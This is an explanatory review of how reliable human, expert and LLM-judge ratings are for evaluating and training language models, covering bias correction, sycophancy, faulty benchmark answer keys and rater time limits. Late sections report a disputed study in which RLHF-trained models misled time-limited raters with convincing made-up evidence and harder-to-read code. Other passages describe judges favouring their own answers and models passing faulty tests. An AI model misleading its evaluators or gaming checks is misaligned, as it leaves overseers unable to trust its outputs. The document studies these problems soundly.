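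Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key took the place of expert ratings. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the trusted sample and measured the judges' error rates only on Qwen's answers to them. The table gives the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

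| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's sample for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with a separate sample for each | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The estimates are medians over many resamplings, so the leads can differ slightly from the gaps between the scores. The shared correction made the judge's error far worse. Its 95% interval for the lead was −49 to −19 points, entirely below zero, which puts the wrong model ahead. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimated lead was −21.8 points, and the interval was again entirely below zero.

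Mistral Large's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passed, was 99% for Qwen but only 75% for Gemma. The correction used Qwen's sensitivity for Gemma, so it counted nearly all of Gemma's failed answers as wrong. Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen, then multiplied the error by about 2.6.

The general formula shows how small differences grow. If the developer uses another model's error rates, the bias in the corrected score is:

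(θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The differences are the new model's values minus the other model's, and the denominator uses the other model's values. Suppose the new model is right 80% of the time, the judge's sensitivity is 5 points lower for it, the specificity is the same and the denominator is 0.5. The corrected score will be 8 points too low. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen if the developer adapts it to share a trusted sample in this way, so switching to PPI++ doesn't help.

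Using a separate sample for each model gave better results, but they were still inaccurate. With the same total number of expert ratings, split evenly between the models, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. With twice as many ratings, it still overstated the lead, at 14.2 points. The overestimate was similar for both judges, whose ratings were corrected using the same trusted questions, so those questions may have been unrepresentative.

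In mathematics, Gemma led the other model by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Both intervals excluded zero. The difference in the judge's quality between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, so a developer who checked for a difference would have found no clear warning. PPI++ put Gemma less than a point behind, with intervals that included the true gap.

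Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals. The developer then needs expert ratings of answers from each model, which removes much of the expected saving.

### The minimum size of a trusted sample

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most specific advice on small samples. The paper introduces evalstats, a free program that applies PPI++ to common statistical tests. The program corrects an LLM judge's ratings only if it has at least 15 expert ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or prompt in a comparison, so comparing five models would take at least 150.

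A flawed judge can look perfect in a very small sample. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of a model's answers has a 46% chance of making no such mistake in a sample of 15, and a 21% chance in a sample of 30. If the judge and the experts agree on every item, the correction treats the judge as flawless and the interval comes out far too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to such a sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

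Thirty ratings are enough to apply the correction but often too few to support a decision. The next table gives the approximate number of expert ratings needed for a 95% interval of a given width, assuming a true pass rate near 50% and unlimited judge ratings.

| Margin of error | No judge | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.5 | ρ² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 77 | 48 | 19 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 307 | 192 | 77 |
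| ±2 points | 2,400 | 1,920 | 1,200 | 480 |

Detecting a difference of a few points still takes hundreds or thousands of expert ratings unless the judge is excellent. The best share of items to send to experts also depends on what each kind of rating costs.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each expert rating worth about 1.5. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the trouble. With a limited number of judge ratings, the developer can estimate the value of the whole sample as:

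effective number of expert ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/total))

Here n is the number of items experts rate, and the total includes the items that only the judge rates. For the 200-answer example, this gives the same 380 as before.

The simulations also show why a developer shouldn't skip the correction when agreement is high. Arawjo used biased judges to compare equally good systems and counted how often a standard test found a difference, which should happen 5% of the time. On five-point ratings, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random error, so even a small bias can produce a significant difference. On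 yes/no ratings, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

In a simulation, a judge that favoured long answers scored two versions of a writing tool on 60 items each. The version that wrote more plainly was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower because its answers were shorter. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings per version put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, which would have reassured most developers.

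A larger sample helps less if the developer chooses it badly. Arawjo advises picking the items at random and, when models share a test set, having experts rate the same items for every model. The developer should also adjust the judge's instructions using data outside the trusted sample. Otherwise, the judge will do better on that sample than on other data, and the correction will underestimate its errors.

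### A ranking that held up in an A/B test

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or existing datasets with known answers. Divekar (2026), who works at Amazon, also reports a commercial test in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. Divekar adapted PPI++ to search engines, where people rate individual results but the developer wants a score for the whole search, in this case the share of the top few results that were relevant.

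On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human-rated searches gave an estimate with a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches rated by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced this to 3.50 points, about the same as using 48 human-rated searches alone. The model's ratings cost $946, or more than $50 for each of the 18 additional human-rated searches they replaced. Most of that money was wasted, since 3,000 model-rated searches gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 if the cost is proportional to the number of searches. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, reduced the standard error to 3.86 points for $79.

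Divekar then used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human ratings, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 model ratings. The uncorrected model ratings were too high for all three versions and didn't distinguish between them, while the corrected scores ranked them clearly. An A/B test with customers confirmed the order, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4% and clicks by almost 6%.

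This is encouraging, but it is a single ranking of three systems, which a random guess would get right one time in six. Divekar compared the corrected scores with the uncorrected judge's, but not with a ranking from the 100 human ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

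## Whether rating errors cancel out

A trusted sample is worth paying for only if cheap ratings tend to err in the same direction. If their errors were purely random, a developer could buy more cheap ratings instead of paying experts.

Some rating error is certainly random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that model judges often score the same text differently from one run to the next, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. A developer can remove this variation by running the judge many times and averaging the scores, but the judge's average score may still be too high or too low.

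When a developer compares models, biases matter most if they favour something one model does more than another, such as writing long answers.

### Length, position and style

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, measured several such biases in people and model judges on the same scale. A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena gives each model a single rating, chosen so that the gaps between ratings predict the votes as well as possible. Polyrating lets a model's rating vary with the answer it gave:

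rating in one comparison = model's base rating + sum of (weight × feature of the answer)

The features include the answer's length and readability. Each model has its own base rating, but all models share the same feature weights. If models tend to win more often with their longer answers, those extra wins raise the weight on length rather than the models' base ratings. Multiplying a feature's weight by the average difference in that feature between the two answers gives the bias in rating points. For length in people's votes, the bias is 130.74 × 0.312, or about 41 points.

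The next table gives results for human voters on Chatbot Arena and a model judge on WildBench, another set of comparisons. For scale, the best model on Chatbot Arena was 50 points ahead of the tenth best.

| Feature of the answer | People (points) | Model judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | +41 | +48 |
| In the favoured position | +3 | +38 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | +8 | 0 |
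| More repetitive | −5 | +9 |
| Easier to read | +11 | −4 |

The length effect in people's votes is about 41, with a margin of error of about 2 points. More votes would shrink the margin, but the estimate would stay about the same. Adding model ratings wouldn't remove the effect, since both kinds of rating favour length. It would help only where their biases are opposite, as with repetition and readability.

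These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat. Longer answers may be more complete, so some of the preference for length could be correct. The two columns also come from different prompts and models, and the judges date from 2024.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with because the developer controls the order of the answers. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer in 20% of comparisons and otherwise prefers model A's answer 60% of the time. If A's answer always comes first, A's win rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If the order is random, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%. Shuffling turns the bias into random error that favours neither model, although the resulting win rate slightly understates A's lead.

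A developer can't shuffle length, but can estimate its effect and subtract it. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a model judge, adjusts for length, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that such adjustments bring a judge's results closer to people's. But people also favour long answers, so a judge that matched them exactly would still have a length bias.

Dekoninck and colleagues did not measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1 gave their own answers win rates about 10% and 25% higher, respectively, than people did. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they considered their data too limited to determine whether models show self-preference. All three models are now obsolete. If a judge does favour itself, running it again will reproduce the preference. Using judges from several developers would spread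 the advantage over several models, but a model with no related judge would still be at a disadvantage.

### Confident answers that hide errors

Style can also affect whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) first asked crowd workers on Prolific to rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

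The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, so a text containing them could still get a good score.

Asking about errors directly did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these below the answer shown beside them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

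In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed how confident the answers sounded by giving the models hidden instructions to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers rated 1,500 of the resulting texts, with separate groups again marking errors and rating overall quality. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

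Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, by 5.3 percentage points in cautious answers, 16.2 in ordinary ones and 22.3 in assertive ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

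A developer who used these workers to compare a cautious model with an assertive one could therefore pick the less accurate model. Collecting several ratings of each answer wouldn't help much if most workers trust a confident tone. The researchers' own checks are imperfect because the researchers knew what they were testing, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that grew from 5 to 22 points.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. People may reward confidence, or better answers may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues compared two existing models rather than training one on these ratings. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The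 models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

### Agreement and flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then fitted a model to predict the workers' choices from these comparisons. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

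An answer's agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a worker would choose it. But all else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful answers.

The same researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access compared two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained the mistake, and the other agreed with it convincingly. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. A majority vote would therefore reduce errors on easy items but could increase them on the hardest ones. Because the workers were judging someone else's conversation, the experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether they enjoyed being flattered.

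The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and model ratings, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with a full explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher on 95% of all the misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues had chosen the agreeing replies that another reward model scored highest among thousands of attempts, so ordinary agreeing replies would probably do less well.

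Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a model score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries.

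The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

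In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or personal claims, the preference for agreement was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. This might be because Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF workers were paid to imagine themselves as the user. The two datasets also differ in their people and prompts. The individual figures are uncertain because some categories may contain little more than 100 pairs. The scoring model matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

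Model judges can acquire the same bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for those that, when added to a judge's grading criteria, would make it favour sycophantic answers. They selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A developer who tells a judge to reward empathy may therefore also lead it to reward agreement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in which the raters were the ones being flattered. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some participants read about a dispute and a reply from either a sycophantic model or a critical but polite one, then imagined themselves as the person in the story. Others talked to a model about a conflict.

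Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality. The increase was 0.375 points in a regression in the 2025 version of the paper, about four times its standard error. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But they became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, so a high rating didn't mean the advice was good for them.

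Participants also did not seem to notice the bias. Stanford (2026) reports that they called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models objective at the same rate. Telling raters to mark down flattery may therefore achieve little when they are the ones being flattered. A developer who relies on users' ratings should expect this bias to remain even with millions of ratings.

### Forced choices between reasonable ratings

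Even careful raters can produce misleading ratings if the form doesn't let them say what they think. A comment might be toxic under one sensible reading of the instructions and acceptable under another. If the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater who considers both answers reasonable has to pick one.

Suppose people and a model judge agree on which comments in a set are clearly toxic (20%), clearly acceptable (50%) and open to either reading (30%). If people always label the doubtful comments "not toxic" and the judge always labels them "toxic", people will report that 20% are toxic and the judge will report 50%. Their labels will match on only 70% of the comments even though they interpret every comment the same way, and hiring more people with the same habit will not narrow the gap.

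Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a developer generally can't recover raters' full views from forced choices. If 35% of the verdicts are "toxic", 35% of the comments may be clearly toxic, or 20% may be clearly toxic and another 30% doubtful, with raters calling half of the doubtful ones toxic.

They then tested how this affects the choice of a judge, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. They asked each model for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When rating the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%.

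On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked like the best judge when Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices. Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight on forced choices, was best when they compared all reasonable answers. Claude's decisions about which comments to block were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were. In the final version of the study, which covers nine models, they report that a developer who relies on forced choices can end up with a judge up to 31% worse than the one the researchers' method would select.

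However, the researchers had only people's forced choices, not all the answers they considered reasonable, so they tried different assumptions about how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If that never happened, Claude remained the best judge, but Mistral Small overtook it when the figure was 30% or more. The models' own figures on this task ranged from 4% to 44%, so 30% is plausible for people too, but nobody has measured it. In one setting, raising the figure from zero to just 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs.

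The cheapest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Developers can also let raters tick every reasonable answer, although this may take longer. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers who have already collected forced choices ask for both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their simulations, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

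### Changes in a rater's state

Raters' preferences may also change as they work. After hours of reading about abuse or suicide, for instance, they might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If many raters work on the same material under similar conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for this but offers no rating data showing that it happens. The evidence it cites for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. It is unclear how often people who compare model answers work under similar conditions.

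Their calculation does show why averaging would not remove such a shift. If a fraction f of ratings come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average rate of choosing that kind of answer rises by f × δ. With 20% of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 percentage points, whether there are a thousand ratings or a million.

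Shared conditions would also make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1. The sample would be as precise as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent ratings. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate model answers.

A developer could test the hypothesis with records it may already have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether a rater's choices drift during a session, and whether they shift after a run of distressing prompts or a change in instructions. If the choices were stable after allowing for the topic and the models involved, that would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders usually can't run the most direct test because public datasets rarely record what each rater saw earlier.

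### Disagreement that is not error

So far, a rating that differs from the correct one has counted as an error, but some questions may have no single correct rating. One person may want a blunt answer and another a gentle one, and neither is mistaken about what they want.

Averaging can hide differences between raters. Five raters who score an answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 give it an average of 3, as do five raters who all score it 3. A developer who keeps only the average can't tell an answer that pleases some people and annoys others from one that leaves everyone indifferent. A majority vote discards even more information. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a model that follows the majority on every prompt will never give the other 40% what they want.

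Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research suggesting that differences between raters are not always errors. Barbara Plank has argued that these differences often carry information, and Aida Davani and colleagues found that models that learn each rater's perspective can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes. Other work shows that raters' identities and beliefs affect what they label as toxic. The average rating therefore depends on whom the developer hires, and buying more ratings from the same pool only gives a more precise estimate of that pool's opinion.

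This objection is strong for questions of taste and values, but not every disagreement is a difference of opinion. Crowd workers who overlook a false statement because it sounds confident are wrong about a fact. A developer can check for random disagreement by asking the same raters about the same items again. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is random. If they stick to different answers, the cause may be a real difference of opinion or a lasting mistake, and the developer needs evidence about the item itself to tell which.

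### Which errors aggregation removes

Whether random or shared errors are larger depends on how many ratings the developer averages. A single yes/no rating has a variance of up to 0.25, so its typical random error is up to 50 percentage points, much larger than any bias measured above. Averaging more ratings shrinks the random error but not the bias, so the bias is larger once the number of ratings exceeds 0.25/bias².

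| Shared bias | Ratings needed before bias is the larger error |
|---|---|
| 22.3 points (factual errors missed in assertive answers) | 5 |
| 5.3 points (factual errors missed in cautious answers) | 89 |
| 3 points (illustrative change in raters' state) | 278 |

Most of the error in one rating is usually random, as supporters of cheap ratings argue. But developers compare models using hundreds or thousands of ratings, and at that scale even a bias of a few points matters more than the remaining random error.

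Aggregation removes accidental clicks and a judge's variation between runs. It also reduces the effect of personal habits if the raters are varied enough to have different ones, and the effect of position bias if the answers are shown in random order. It does not remove a shared preference for long, confident or flattering answers, or a shared way of resolving doubtful cases. The developer has to change the task, the raters or the calculation to address those.

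## Whether better pay buys correct ratings

Higher pay gets a developer raters who know the subject and have time to think. Their error rate is hard to measure because nobody better is available to check their work. Researchers instead compare experts with one another, or re-examine answer keys that experts have already approved.

### How often professionals agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and completed the tasks. Others in the same occupation then compared the human work with a model's, without labels showing which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average.

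Agreement between two professionals who judged the same work averaged 71%. A preference for the model scores 1, a preference for the human scores 0 and a tie scores 0.5, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores. Random verdicts would average 50% agreement if nobody chose a tie, and 56% if all three verdicts were equally likely.

Suppose that every comparison has a correct verdict, that nobody chooses a tie and that experts err independently. If each expert is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 71% gives a = 0.82, so each expert would be wrong 18% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would be right 92% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right 96% of the time.

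More experts would then reduce errors, but at a high price. The main results use nine comparisons per task for each model, because three professionals graded each of three outputs. Over 220 tasks, this comes to 1,980 comparisons, which would take at least about 2,000 hours of expert time. The tasks' average length and value imply a wage of about $42 an hour, so grading one model would cost roughly $83,000 or more.

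Extra graders help only if there is a correct verdict to find. The professionals judged style and layout as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on which the graders care about more. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert might have recognized a favourite model from these signs.

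OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Its margin over chance was between two-thirds and three-quarters of the professionals' margin, depending on the figure used for chance. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own answers higher. The professionals also agreed with each other most about the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a person's. Even experts' comparisons become less consistent as models approach their level.

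### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

Questions with a single right answer leave less room for taste, but people still have to write the answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Reviewers with graduate degrees assessed the questions but did not have to verify the full reasoning behind each answer.

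The organizers wanted only questions that leading models got wrong. This rule selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly will seem to fail. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models' answers were marked wrong in about 13,000. If, for illustration, 4% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these were among the 13,000, they would make up 2,800 of them, or 22%.

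In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own agent and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's makers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, about half FutureHouse's figure. They had students from top American universities solve samples of questions in full, and discussed any objections with the people who wrote the questions. For biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, so the method of counting may explain much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's. One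 expert's objection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the original answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, approving 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. One revised question concerns a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model will accept a draft if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences, and the revised answer is exactly 100%. Even this correction depends on whether one reads the question as being about the algorithm or about real machines running it.

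Leading models scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher on the corrected exam. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of these gains suggests that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text-only exam. The models' ranking stayed the same apart from one tie, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5.

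The corrections may inflate the models' scores somewhat, because the experts who made the final decisions also saw answers and suggested repairs from leading models. A revision that wrongly changed the answer key to match the models' answer would raise their scores too. For the uncertain questions, more money might buy the missing specialist knowledge, but it can't settle a question on which specialists disagree.

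### Tests that fail correct code

Expert reviewers also missed many faults in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that METR's maintainers examined. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, then keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

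In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

METR's maintainers mostly found the opposite error, code that passed the tests but wasn't good enough to use. The two findings are compatible because METR mainly reviewed code that had passed, while OpenAI looked at tasks that its model kept failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI's audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

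OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are faulty too. Some tests are too strict, and others are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass.

### What faulty questions do to a high score

Let e be the share of faulty questions, s a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the share of faulty questions that it nevertheless passes. Then:

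measured score = s × (1 − e) + m × e

A perfect model that passes none of the faulty questions scores 1 − e.

| Test | Faulty or disputed questions | Score of a perfect model that fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Its biology, chemistry and health questions | about 18% | 82% |
| The same, if one dissenter is enough | 25% | 75% |
| Its chemistry and biology questions, FutureHouse audit | about 30% | 70% |
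| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | 83.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | 70% |

Such faults barely affect a weak model's score. If 15.4% of questions are faulty, a model that answers 20% of the sound ones correctly scores about 17%. A model that answers 98% of the sound ones correctly scores 82.9%, so it appears to fail 17.1% of the test, and about nine-tenths of those failures come from faulty questions.

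Faulty questions can also reverse a ranking. A second model that answers 96% of the sound questions correctly would score 81.2% overall. If it also gives the expected answers to 15% of the faulty ones, perhaps because those answers were in its training data, it would score 83.5% and rank above the better model.

Real models do pass faulty questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included information about the setting from published release notes. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 70% of the tasks are sound but the best score reached 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks.

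### Answers that take too long to check

The people who audited these tests could study each question at length, but most raters have only a few minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well skilled people rate with so little time. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to check answers about long passages. Each question had two answers, and a model argued for one. The raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Another ten raters, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

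The raters had good reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who was always right would have made about $60 an hour. On programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

The raters still made many mistakes, even before Wen and colleagues trained the models with RLHF. They were wrong on 41% to 43% of the passage questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and on 31% of the programs.

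The time limit probably explains much of the difficulty with passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. A developer could get better ratings by paying for enough time to read, though each rating would cost about five times as much.

When judging programs, raters relied on a few simple test cases, 2.4 on average in a pilot. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all of them (0.49), so they measured success on easy cases better than overall correctness.

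Wen and colleagues then trained the models in three ways. For passages, they used either a reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. The next table shows how the raters' errors changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
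|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall, raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Those answers contained fewer contradictions and more convincing made-up evidence, and the trained models' programs were harder to read. One incorrect program from a trained model passed all of the rater's own test cases but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same task passed 58% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to spot.

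### Doubts about the training result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and reported major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran only that one, and found no evidence for the original claims.

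In a check of their own, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, and the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when wrong. This suggests that the training could work, but it doesn't show that the other rewards resembled those a developer would use, so it remains unproven that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

The raters' errors before training matter more for the question of pay. Skilled people offered a bonus for accuracy still approved at least three in ten of the wrong answers they saw. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to find.

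### Mistakes that more care would prevent

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often worry that raters will make mistakes on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. One has argued that ordinary mistakes could be just as dangerous.

When a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, the ratings favour the right behaviour if some well-behaved model would earn a higher average reward than any badly behaved one. Errors in the ratings can give a badly behaved model the highest reward, and training then favours that model instead. On this view, choosing what to reward is partly a problem of data quality.

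Researchers have proposed methods for judging difficult work, such as having two models debate in front of a person. A method that works in theory could still fail if raters misread their instructions or click carelessly.

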